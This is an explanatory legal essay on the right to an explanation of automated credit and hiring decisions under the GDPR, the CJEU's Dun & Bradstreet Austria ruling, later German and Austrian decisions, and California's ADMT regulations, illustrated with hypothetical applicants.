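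People can request information under Article 15 after a decision has been made, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi based their argument about that article on its wording. The wording matches that of Articles 13 and 14, which suggested to them that it requires the same information. They thought the phrase "envisaged consequences" made little sense for a decision already made, because it refers to the future. The German version refers to the consequences that the controller intends, which also suggested a general description. They also argued that if the legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover reasons for individual decisions, the legislators would probably have repeated Recital 71's phrase "an explanation of the decision reached".

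They also compared national laws implementing the 1995 Directive, which gave people "knowledge of the logic involved". French and British law required controllers to disclose the factors they considered but not the exact weight of each. German law let people who had received an unfavourable automated decision ask for the main reasons, and a separate provision let them learn the "logical structure" of the processing. German legislators would hardly have needed both provisions if the logic had included the reasons. On this view, people in Germany could have lost protection when the GDPR replaced the national law.

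The historical argument has weaknesses, several of which Wachter and colleagues acknowledged. Courts had produced little case law on the phrase in more than twenty years. In a 2014 case about SCHUFA, Germany's federal court left the question of the logic open because it found that a human had made the decision. Austria's data protection commission once said the duty could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets. National practice was therefore sparse and mixed, though it mostly favoured the narrow reading. Wachter and colleagues thought it plausible but unlikely that future courts would read Article 15 broadly.

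Selbst and Powles argued that, since these articles give rights to the data subject, "meaningful" information has to be meaningful to her, and she is unlikely to be a programmer. They proposed a functional test of what the information enables her to do. At a minimum, it should let her exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, she should understand a refusal well enough to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination.

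Beyond that minimum they wanted flexibility, because a rule that always required developers to give the main factors behind a decision might exclude useful models that could be explained in some other way. They found support in other language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the French has *utiles* and the Dutch *nuttige*, both meaning useful, and the German has *aussagekräftige*, roughly informative. Both sides could therefore quote the German text, one for "meaningful" and the other for "envisaged".

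Selbst and Powles offered two readings of "envisaged consequences". The words might refer to what happens next, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate. Or they might qualify the duty to explain the logic, so that the bank would have to say how its system treats this particular applicant. The second reading would require an individual explanation every time, but Selbst and Powles did not choose between the two, so their case for reasons after a refusal rests mainly on the functional test.

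Malgieri and Comandé reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), which appeared in the same journal issue. By "legibility" they meant transparency combined with comprehensibility, so that people can both get information about a system and understand that information for themselves. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and argued that both the architecture of an algorithm and its implementation must be legible. For Ines, the architecture would include the four features and the points. The implementation would include the setting in which the bank uses them, such as the purpose of the score and its effect on applicants.

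The functional test gives a court a clearer standard to apply than "legibility" does. But it assumes that Article 15 shares the purpose of Article 22, although under Recital 63 access is meant to let people "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing". Wachter and colleagues took that recital as a sign that access was never meant to provide reasons. One could equally argue that Ines cannot verify the lawfulness of her refusal from a description that would be the same for every applicant.

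### How many decisions the right would cover

Wachter and colleagues also argued that even a right to reasons would cover few decisions. The duty to explain the logic is certain to apply only to decisions covered by Article 22, and they feared that a nominal human role could take a decision outside it. Parliament had wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text omits "predominantly". Selbst and Powles answered that the provisions would be almost pointless if any trivial human involvement were enough to avoid them. Malgieri and Comandé likewise argued that decisions with nominal human involvement still count as solely automated.

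A right to an explanation derived from the power to contest in Article 22(3) would not apply where national law authorises the decision, but one derived from Article 15 would. Wachter and colleagues also worried that Article 22 might only let people object to automated decisions. A bank could then make such decisions freely until somebody complained, without triggering the safeguards.

### The regulators' guidelines

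The 2018 guidelines that require human review to be meaningful also deal with explanations, and they contain support for each side of the dispute. The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities before the GDPR applied, finished them that February. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in May.

Commentators on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) highlighted the advice that companies should find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision. Companies need not always explain the algorithm in detail or disclose it in full. The final guidelines add that the information should be comprehensive enough for people to understand the reasons for the decision. They also repeat Recital 71's list of safeguards, including an explanation, and say that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been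 made and on what basis".

On Article 15, however, the guidelines agree with Wachter and colleagues. The guidelines describe Article 15(1)(h) as a duty to give information about envisaged consequences rather than an explanation of a particular decision. A controller answering an access request should provide general information, notably the factors it considers and their weight at an aggregate level. This information should also help the person challenge the decision.

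It is hard to see how a bank could always do both. Ines might learn from aggregate weights that payment history matters a lot to the bank's scores, but she would not learn that the bank had a missed payment on file. Kaminski could reasonably treat the guidelines as evidence that regulators expected real explanations, but a bank's lawyer could cite the passage on Article 15 against her.

### What Ines would learn

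| Reading | Before she applies | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | That software scores applicants, what kinds of data it uses, and that a low score can lead to refusal | The same description on request, plus a copy of her data |
| Selbst and Powles | A general description that a lay applicant can use | Enough to decide whether to contest the refusal or claim discrimination |
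| 2018 guidelines | The main characteristics considered, where the data come from and why they are relevant | The factors and their general weight, in a form that helps her challenge the refusal |

The readings hardly differ before Ines applies, but they could differ greatly afterwards, though the copy of her data complicates the comparison. Suppose she has never missed a payment and the record saying otherwise is a mistake. If the bank had published its full formula and threshold, she would have calculated 24 − 18 + 6 = 12 and wrongly expected to get the loan, even though the general explanation was accurate. To find the error, she needs to know what the bank has on file.

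Even on the narrow reading, she could see the missed payment in the copy of her data and, if the record were wrong, might have it corrected without receiving reasons. Otherwise the copy would not help much, because she would have four facts about herself but no way to tell that the missed payment took off 10 points, that three years in her job added 6, or that she was 8 points short.

When the model is opaque, the narrow reading gives her only a list of perhaps hundreds of data points. Selbst and Powles's reading would require the bank to tell her something usable about her own result. The legal debate largely set aside the technical question of whether the bank could do so reliably.

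### What was still open when the Court took up the question

The disagreement was about how much followed from the status of Recital 71, the wording of Article 22(3) and the timing of notices under Article 13, none of which was really disputed.

An Austrian court referred the question about Article 15(1)(h) to the Court of Justice in 2022. Before answering it, the Court removed part of the case for a narrow right in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It read Article 22 as a prohibition, which means that people don't have to object first, and it interpreted "decision" broadly, which made the article harder to avoid. The two main doubts were whether identical words in Articles 13 and 15 must require identical information, and whether the right to contest a decision affects what a person can learn through an access request.

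In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with Mittelstadt and Russell, Wachter repeated that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. As a practical alternative, the paper proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, which a company can do without disclosing how its model works.

In February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. The scholars who debated the question in 2017 seem to have published little on the ruling, but others have continued the discussion. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) places the right in Articles 13 to 15 without reservation and discusses it alongside Article 86 of the AI Act. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability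 by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still calls the requirement "fundamental – yet controversial". The ruling leaves little room to dispute whether Article 15 grants a right, but people can still disagree about what a bank must tell someone like Ines.

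## What the EU Court of Justice says an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice answered the scholars' question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a woman known as CK because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that specialises in them. CK wanted to know how D&B had reached that result, and the Court set out what she could demand.

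### A good score and a refusal

CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019 the court found that she could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score. It held that D&B had breached Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not properly justified withholding the information.

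That ruling became final, but D&B sent CK nothing further. When she asked Vienna's city council to enforce it, the council declined because it thought D&B had already done enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B owed her. The court noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information D&B had given her, but that in the profile D&B had actually produced, she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

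The Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. It was concerned that companies could give people like CK incorrect information if those people had no way to check it. The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. After that judgment, the Vienna court kept its questions because it still did not know how much detail D&B had to give.

### How the Court read Article 15

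The Court began by comparing the language versions of the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" emphasise usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance. The English and German words can mean both that information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which software uses personal data to obtain a specific result.

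The Court then looked at the context and held that the plain-language rule in Article 12(1) applies to everything a controller must provide under Article 15, including information about automated decisions. It also repeated its point from SCHUFA that the right of access in Article 15 forms a whole with the duties to inform in Articles 13 and 14.

The Court derived a right to an explanation mainly from the purpose of the right of access. In general, access lets people check that their data are correct and lawfully processed, so that they can have errors corrected or go to court. For automated decisions, the Court held, the main purpose is to let people use the safeguards in Article 22(3), above all to give their point of view and contest the decision. People cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a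 "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

That phrase comes from the Advocate General's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024). Advocates General are independent advisers who propose an answer that the judges may reject. The judges followed most of this opinion.

### What became of the scholars' arguments

The Court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15. It did not dispute the claim by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi that the recital creates no duty by itself, nor did it add an explanation to the list in Article 22(3), which they had thought impossible. Under the recital, people "should" have a right to an explanation, but the Court wrote that they "must" have one.

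The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision is still useful for describing what a bank might tell Ines. But the Court requires an explanation of both the mechanism and the result, so a bank can no longer explain only the mechanism.

They had also argued that the same words in Articles 13 and 15 must require the same information, which could only be general because Article 13 applies before any decision is made. The Court accepted that the provisions belong together, but it based its reading of Article 15 mainly on the need to contest a decision, which arises only afterwards. It did not explain what this means for notices under Article 13, but the same words presumably require different information at different times. The Court also did not mention the drafting history, which was among the best evidence for a narrow right.

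Selbst and Powles came much closer to the Court's reasoning with their functional test, which is based on what the information enables a person to do. Richard de la Tour cited their article for it. Mendoza and Bygrave suggested that a right to contest a decision implies a right to an explanation, and this also became a premise of the ruling. However, the Court located the right to an explanation in Article 15, so it should also apply where national law authorises the decision.

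### The standard

A controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and a general account of how scoring works is not enough. D&B must therefore explain the calculation that produced CK's bad profile. The Court added that if this profile did differ from the result D&B had given CK, D&B would also have to explain the difference as part of the logic involved.

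The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used. The English text of the judgment goes no further on this point, but the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its fuller wording fits the Court's reasoning better, because Ines could not contest a refusal if she knew only that the bank had looked at her income.

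The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court ruled out merely sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, and describing every step of the process in detail. It quoted the regulators' 2018 guidelines on this point. But the complexity of the system does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain, so a bank that uses a thousand decision trees must still make the result understandable.

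The Court suggested one way to explain profiling like D&B's. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered this only as a possibility, and other kinds of explanation may also satisfy the standard.

Finally, the Court distinguished the right to an explanation from the general right of access to personal data in the opening words of Article 15(1). People can use the general right to check whether their data are correct, and CK can use it to obtain the profile that D&B produced about her, which is also personal data.

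### The expert's list

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to determine the minimum D&B should disclose, and the expert asked for much more than the Court of Justice later did. Here is the list applied to Ines's scorecard.

| The expert's item | In Ines's case | The Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | €2,400, €9,000, one missed payment, three years | She must be able to understand which data the bank used |
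| The mathematical formula | The four terms of the scorecard | A complex formula is not enough by itself |
| The value she received for each factor | +24, −18, −10, +6 | Did not mention it |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Whether €2,430 also earns 24 points | Did not mention it |
| Other people's scores under the same rule | Results for other applicants | If the bank objects that these are protected, an authority or court decides what she sees |

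The last item was meant to let CK check the others. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert wanted at least 25 comparable, non-anonymised profiles from the same period. With enough profiles, CK or someone helping her could have tested whether the formula produced the scores that D&B gave other people.

The Court did not rule on each item in the list. Richard de la Tour had doubted that it could, since it interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it. The Vienna court therefore had to apply a general standard, and could in principle still order D&B to disclose the value of each factor, as long as CK could understand the answer.

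### Can the person check the explanation?

The Advocate General had thought the information must be both intelligible and complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He also thought it should describe how the criteria were weighted. He did not think this required disclosing the algorithm, and he suggested anonymised examples of similar cases could help.

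The Court adopted only part of this. It cited his opinion on the meaning of "meaningful" and on the right to an explanation, but not the passages on verification. The Vienna court had asked directly whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine whether it is accurate. The Court answered that question together with two others and did not mention verification in its answer. Its remarks on checking accuracy concern the personal data, not the explanation of the calculation.

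The explanation must be true, because it must describe what the controller actually applied, but the Court did not clearly require that the person be able to verify it. Arguably, she must be able to verify it to contest a decision effectively, which would bring back the Advocate General's requirement. Otherwise, an authority or a court has to check it, and can order the controller to disclose its files.

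Ines can at least check that 24 − 18 − 10 + 6 equals 2. CK realised something was wrong only because D&B had sent her a good score, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal. If D&B had sent her a bad score with an equally false account of the weighting, she would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

### Three letters to Ines

Suppose Ines asks her bank for an explanation and the bank has three draft replies, each with a copy of her data attached.

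In the first draft, the bank tells Ines that her score is 2 and that it lends only to people who score 10 or more. This is concise, plain and true, but it is almost certainly not enough. Ines cannot tell from it which data the bank used. The copy of her data does not help much, because it will also contain things like her address and date of birth, and she would have to guess whether these affected her score.

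The second draft consists of the scorecard's formula and the threshold. The Court excluded the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", but it is debatable whether a formula with four terms and school arithmetic is complex. Ines could put in her own figures and get 2. If the bank also explained what each letter stands for, a court might well accept this draft, though the bank would then be sending more than a formula. A bank that sent her all the trees in a model made of a thousand decision trees would clearly fail, even though it had disclosed its model just as fully. Under this standard, the owner of an interpretable model may be able to explain a decision by disclosing the model and what its terms mean, an option the owner of an opaque model does not have.

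In the third draft, the bank writes:

> We refused your application because your score was 2 and we require 10. Your income of €2,400 added 24 points and your three years in your job added 6. Your debt of €9,000 took off 18 points and one missed payment took off 10. Without the missed payment, your score would have been 12 and we would have granted the loan.

This draft meets the Court's standard for explaining the logic. Ines learns which data the bank used, how each item affected the result, and what would have changed it. To comply with the rest of Article 15(1)(h), the bank should add a sentence on the consequences, such as whether the refusal affects a later application.

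A bank would take a risk by sending only the last sentence of the third draft. The Court said it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, but it was referring to variation in "the personal data taken into account". Ines would not learn from that sentence that the bank had considered her income, debt and job.

If a credit bureau had computed the score, it might not be able to write the third draft in full, because it may not know the bank's threshold. The "result" the bureau must explain is the score, so Ines may need one letter from the bureau and another from the bank to understand her refusal.

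### Germany: the score without each item

National courts and authorities started applying the judgment within weeks, and most have asked for something close to the third draft. The most precise order came from a first-instance court in Bavaria, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (29 April 2025). A woman had applied to a series of banks for consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them had refused. The credit agency that scored her had told her which data it held but not how strongly each item affected her score, or in which direction.

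The court ordered the agency to tell her, for each score that had led to a refusal, the result, the data it had used, and the score she would have had without each item. Ines's answer would look like this:

| Item left out | Score | At a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Refused |
| Monthly income | −22 | Refused |
| Existing debt | 20 | Granted |
| Missed payments | 12 | Granted |
| Years in current job | −4 | Refused |

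She can work out the points for every item by subtraction. This method can mislead when, for example, a model deducts points once for any number of missed payments and a person has missed two. Leaving out either one doesn't change the score, so both would wrongly appear harmless. The court therefore required the agency to group similar items where leaving out a single one makes no difference.

The court chose this form of explanation because it helps people avoid behaviour that harms their score. It thought the mathematical derivation would be useless to them but useful to outsiders interested in the agency's trade secrets. It awarded her €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness, although it accepted that the banks might have refused her anyway. The agency had announced that it would give similar information in future cases.

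The method suits a scorecard, where leaving an item out means giving it no points. In a model that combines its features in complicated ways, there may be several ways to leave an item out, and they can give different scores. The Bayreuth court did not say which to use.

In late 2025 the Wiesbaden administrative court decided the SCHUFA case, which it had earlier referred to the EU Court of Justice. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96%. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court held that abstract or general information was not enough and that SCHUFA had to set out the procedure and principles for the individual case. Hesse's data protection authority must now take action against SCHUFA, but can choose how.

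### Austria: "positive, negative or neutral"

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for credit bureaus on 11 March 2025, less than two weeks after the judgment. The authority wrote that it expected a high standard, that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and that it could impose fines.

It applied that standard on 25 September. A man had applied for an energy contract through a service provider, and within a minute he received a welcome email followed by a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier had automatically requested a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The man said the score was 403, and the supplier's letters suggested that it rejected anyone at 400 or above. When he asked the bureau for the logic, it sent him a list of variables and wrote that each could have a positive, negative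 or neutral effect.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that this explained nothing, because no other effect is conceivable. It was equally unimpressed by the information that unpaid bills hurt a score and property helps it, which everyone knows. It ordered both companies to send a proper answer within four weeks. The answer had to:

- disclose which specific personal data went into the score and the mathematical and statistical principles behind it;
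- make clear how important each input was and how it influenced the result;
- describe how the score could affect whether a contract is concluded, carried out or ended;
- be easy to access and understandable to an average person.

This is stricter than the Court's wording, which did not expressly require disclosing the importance of each input, and is close to what the Advocate General proposed. The authority also held that the supplier could lawfully automate its refusals, because it received at least 6,000 applications a month and could not reasonably check them by hand. The supplier still had to explain the refusal. The decision was open to appeal.

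The judgment seems to give people more than some commentators have suggested. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), posted on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law the week after the ruling, called it a first step that still did not entitle consumers to obtain the weighting of their data directly. But under the ruling, only information that a controller claims is protected goes to an authority or court, and the Bayreuth and Austrian orders both required companies to explain the effect of each item of data to the person concerned.

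### Who can ask

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on 11 June 2026 that a person can demand an explanation only if a concrete automated decision has affected them. In that case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court had thought it enough that such scores can lead companies to refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The higher court overturned this because nobody had established that the company had refused him anything.

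German courts also look for a specific refusal. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score* (2025), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) holds that claimants cannot get an injunction against scoring unless they show a decision that rested decisively on the score. The woman in the Bayreuth case likewise had to show that each lender had turned her down. Once she had, the court presumed that lenders who pay for scores rely on them, and the agency had to prove otherwise.

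This limit would not stop Ines, who has already been refused, but it would stop someone who wants to know how a bureau scores them before they apply for a mortgage, which is perhaps when an explanation would be most useful.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also decided on 11 June 2026 that the general statistics a bureau uses in a score are not personal data, even if the bureau uses them to rate a particular person. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court left open whether a bureau must disclose them as part of the logic. If a bureau lowered Ines's score because of the default rate in her district, she could not demand that rate as part of her data, but she would have a good argument for being told about it as part of the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice wrote that the "logic involved" can cover the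 use of "personal data and other data", and Ines would not understand why her score had fallen without knowing the rate.

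## What California requires a business to explain

California's regulations spell out much of what a business must explain to a person, whereas courts and regulators in Germany and Austria had to work out what a company must tell someone it has scored from one phrase in the GDPR. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to make a significant decision about someone must give that person a notice beforehand (section 7220) and an explanation on request (section 7222). Section 7221 adds a right to opt out, with exceptions.

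These duties apply only to a "business" as the CCPA defines it, which generally excludes nonprofits and government agencies. A company counts if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

Suppose Ines lives in California and asks an online lender of that size for a loan for her catering business. The lender uses the same scorecard, with dollars in place of euros, and no employee looks at the result. The purpose of the loan matters because most personal loans fall outside these rules.

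### The notice before use

The lender must give Ines the notice before or when it collects the data it plans to run through the scorecard. If it already holds her data for another purpose, it must notify her before using them in the scorecard. It may combine the notice with the general privacy notice that the CCPA already requires.

The notice has to state the lender's specific purpose, and a generic phrase such as "to make a significant decision" will not do. It must also tell Ines about her rights to opt out and to ask for an explanation, and that the lender may not retaliate against her for using them. The lender can put the remaining items behind a link, but it must explain them in plain language: which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the technology produces, how the lender uses it, and how the lender would decide if Ines opted out. The agency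 added the last item after members of the public suggested it, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the document in which it justifies the rules. The lender's notice might read:

> We use software to decide whether to grant business loans. It adds and subtracts points for your income, your debts, your payment history and your time in your current work, and produces one score. If the score is high enough, we grant the loan. No employee takes part. If you opt out, a loan officer will decide from the same documents, usually within five days.

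Every applicant could receive this text, and Ines learns nothing from it about her own chances. It resembles the general description that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought was all the GDPR guaranteed, but its last sentence has no counterpart in the GDPR's list. Ines can act on that sentence immediately by choosing the loan officer.

### The answer to an access request

After the refusal, Ines can send the lender a "request to access ADMT". The lender must verify that the request comes from her and answer within 45 days, which it can extend to 90. It must explain in plain language the specific purpose for which it used the technology on her, the logic, the outcome, and her other rights under the CCPA, with instructions for using them.

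The section's core requirement is that the business's account of the logic "must enable a consumer to understand" how the technology used their data to reach its result about them, so a general account of credit scoring would fail. Under the CPPA's approved text, the account "may include the parameters that generated the output" and the output itself, but neither is required. Read literally, the lender may withhold both the points and the score of 2, provided that Ines still understands what the software did with her data.

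It is unclear how far that permission goes. The CPPA calls the rule a "flexible, performance-based standard", meaning that the business can choose the method but has to achieve the result. For some systems, that may be impossible without disclosing the parameters, and it seems odd to say that someone understands how software produced an output if they don't know what the output was. Suppose the lender writes to Ines that her income and her time in her work raised her score, that her debt and one missed payment lowered it, and that the total was too low. She then knows which data the scorecard used and in which direction each item counted, but not that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment.

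Nobody has yet tested whether such a letter complies, though the agency's reasons suggest it might. The CPPA says consumers should have enough information to decide whether to use their other rights, such as the right to correct inaccurate data, and Ines could see from the letter that she should check the missed payment. But the statute requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a strict enforcer could argue that an explanation is not meaningful if it gives no idea of how much each factor mattered.

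Under the item on outcome, the lender must explain how it used the score to make its decision. The explanation may include whether the score was the only factor, what the other factors were, and what part a human played. The last example is aimed at people whose involvement falls short of the standard for human review, so a lender whose clerk only clicked "confirm" could have to describe the clerk's role to the rejected applicant.

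A business that has used the technology on the same person more than four times in a year may answer with a summary, which mainly helps employers who allocate shifts by software. The business may also choose to compare the person's result with other people's, for example by giving the five most common outputs in the previous year and the share of consumers who received each. These aggregates would show Ines where she stood but, unlike the individual profiles that the expert in CK's case asked for, would not let her check the calculation.

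Section 7222 contains no exception for technology that is too complex to explain, so a lender that uses a thousand decision trees must meet the same standard as one that uses four lines of arithmetic. A separate exception for trade secrets may narrow the duty considerably.

### What the drafts required

The CPPA's formal *Proposed Text of Regulations*, published in November 2024, would have given Ines more. The lender would have had to tell her the output and explain how the logic, "including its assumptions and limitations", applied to her. It would also have had to name the key parameters that affected the output and explain how they applied to her. An earlier CPPA fact sheet, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations*, gave the example of an employer that used emotion-assessment software on a job applicant's interview. The employer would have had to give the applicant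 the score and explain how it used the score in the hiring decision.

The final rules made the parameters and the score optional (a business "may" include them) and dropped the assumptions and limitations. The CPPA said it wanted to reduce the "amount and granularity" of what businesses must provide. It repeatedly justified cuts as a way "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time," and said several times that it might revisit the definitions.

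The proposed text would also have required a business to tell people, within 15 business days of an adverse decision, that it had used ADMT and that they could ask for an explanation. The agency deleted this duty. This cut will probably reduce the number of explanations people receive more than any other. Someone who skimmed the notice months earlier may not realise that software made the decision, so they may never ask.

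Business groups had objected to the drafts as a whole. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that they exceeded the agency's powers under the statute and encroached on work that the legislature and the governor were already doing. This argument had some force against the rules on advertising and on training the technology. It is weaker against the duty to explain, because the statute requires the agency to make businesses disclose the logic and the likely outcome. The amount of detail required is open to debate, but the statute's wording seems to call for some individual explanation.

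Consumer groups wanted a broader scope. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), writing for Consumer Reports, had already complained that the earlier scope was too limited. They worried that businesses, which have a strong incentive to avoid the rules, would use vague terms such as "key factor" to exempt themselves. EPIC (2025) objected that the narrowed definition left out tools that only assist a human decision, ignoring research showing that people rely too much on automated systems. Under that definition, a recruiter who trusts a score too much but meets the conditions for human involvement doesn't have to explain the score to the applicant.

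Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported that the cuts reduced the expected cost of the ADMT rules by 83%, and the board's chair described the result as cut to the bone. Businesses still asked for further cuts. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises comments from some who warned that the rules could still reach decades-old tools, including software that determines who qualifies for a routine bonus. The last consultation drew 575 pages of comments from 70 commentators, according to the National Law Review's *New California Privacy Regulations Passed by Board* (2025), and the agency made no substantive changes. Before the final vote, the board member Alastair Mactaggart reminded colleagues that "nothing is written in stone", as quoted in IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

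The businesses were right that old and simple tools can count as ADMT. The November 2024 text included an example of a company that used a spreadsheet to run a regression on its best managers' data and then to pick whom to promote. The agency later deleted its examples as unnecessary, but kept the principle that a spreadsheet is outside the definition only if it does not replace human decisionmaking. Ines's scorecard is therefore ADMT whether an employee or a learning algorithm set the points, though the difference may still matter under the EU's AI Act.

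### Opting out and appealing

Consumers have both a right to an explanation and a right to opt out. If Ines opts out before she applies, the lender may not run her data through the scorecard, so there will be no result to explain. Opting out afterwards does not undo the refusal, but the lender must stop using the scorecard on her within 15 business days and pass the instruction on to anyone to whom it disclosed her information for processing with it.

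A lender doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer must meet much the same conditions as those for human involvement and must also consider whatever Ines submits. This human-appeal exception is the closest California comes to the GDPR's right to contest a decision, but a lender that offers the opt-out doesn't have to offer an appeal.

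The two rights work best together when the lender chooses to offer an appeal. Ines can ask for the explanation, learn that a missed payment counted against her, and send the reviewer a bank statement proving that she paid. But the regulations don't require the lender to keep the appeal open until it answers her access request, so she may have to argue her appeal before she knows the reasons for the decision.

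Two further exceptions concern schools and employers. An employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job and decide whom to hire, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. The drafts would have required employers to evaluate the technology and adopt policies and training to keep it accurate and fair. The final text dropped those requirements, so an employer can claim the exception without having produced any document showing that it qualifies. None of the exceptions applies to access requests, so an employer that refuses an opt-out must still answer a request for an explanation.

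### Who can enforce the duty

Ines cannot sue the lender for a bad explanation. The CCPA lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches, and it bars them from using its other violations as the basis for a lawsuit under another law. She can complain to the agency, now called CalPrivacy, or to the state's attorney general, but neither is required to act against the business. At the rates set in 2025, penalties reach $2,663 per violation and $7,988 for an intentional one, so the total could be large for a company that has sent the same inadequate letter to thousands of people.

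The agency has begun to use these powers. In September 2025 its board approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, and staff reported hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress, many against companies that did not yet know of them, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). Part of the case concerned job applicants whom the company had not told about their privacy rights, so the agency seems willing to enforce notice requirements in hiring. It is harder to predict whether it will judge the quality of explanations, since that requires someone to compare an explanation letter with the model it describes.

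Here are the duties beside those in the EU.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | General information about the logic and the consequences | Purpose, categories of data, type and use of output, and the process for those who opt out |
| After the decision | On request, normally within one month | On request, normally within 45 days |
| System or individual result | Both: the procedure actually applied, and its result | Both: how the technology processed the person's data, and how the business used the output |
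| Weight of each item | The Court of Justice did not expressly require it; the Bayreuth court and Austria's regulator required something close to it | Optional, if the person can understand the processing without it |
| Form | Concise and intelligible; a complex formula is not enough | Plain language |
| Chance to change the decision | Human intervention and a right to contest, unless national law authorises the decision with safeguards of its own | An opt-out or an appeal, at the business's choice; often neither in hiring |
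| Enforcement | Regulator, or the person's own lawsuit | The agency or the attorney general |

On paper, the explanations required by EU and Californian law are more alike than the long European dispute might suggest. The Californian text expressly requires an explanation of the individual result. Scholars had disputed whether the GDPR requires this. The two laws differ more in the purpose of the explanation and the remedies available. The Court of Justice derived the EU right from the need to contest a decision, and a person in the EU can go to court with the explanation or over the lack of one. A Californian can mostly use hers to correct her data or to appeal, if the business allows appeals.

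### A rejected job applicant

Marcus applies for a warehouse supervisor's job at a large California retail chain. Software scores 200 applications from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads only the 15 highest-scoring ones, which don't include his.

When he uploads his CV, the chain must give him the notice. It might tell him that software compares CVs with the job description to decide whose application a recruiter reads, and that it relies on the hiring exception, so he cannot opt out. Three weeks later he receives a short rejection. The chain does not have to mention the software in it. If Marcus remembers the notice and sends a request, he should get something like this:

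> Our software scored your application 58. The recruiter read only the 15 highest-scoring applications, and the lowest of those scored 81. Your eight years of warehouse experience raised your score. The software found no forklift licence, which the job requires, and this lowered your score the most.

The chain could leave out the figures, but he could hardly understand why he missed the cut unless it told him about the licence. Suppose his CV lists him as a "certified lift-truck operator" and the software failed to recognise the phrase. The CCPA treats inferences a company draws to profile someone as personal information, so he has a good argument that he can ask the chain to correct the error. He cannot make it reconsider him, and somebody else probably has the job by then, so the correction would mostly help with his next application there.

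If the letter revealed that the software had marked him down for something closely tied to his age or a disability, he could bring his own discrimination claim under California's employment law and use the letter as evidence. The chain's lawyers will know this, which gives them a reason to keep such letters short.

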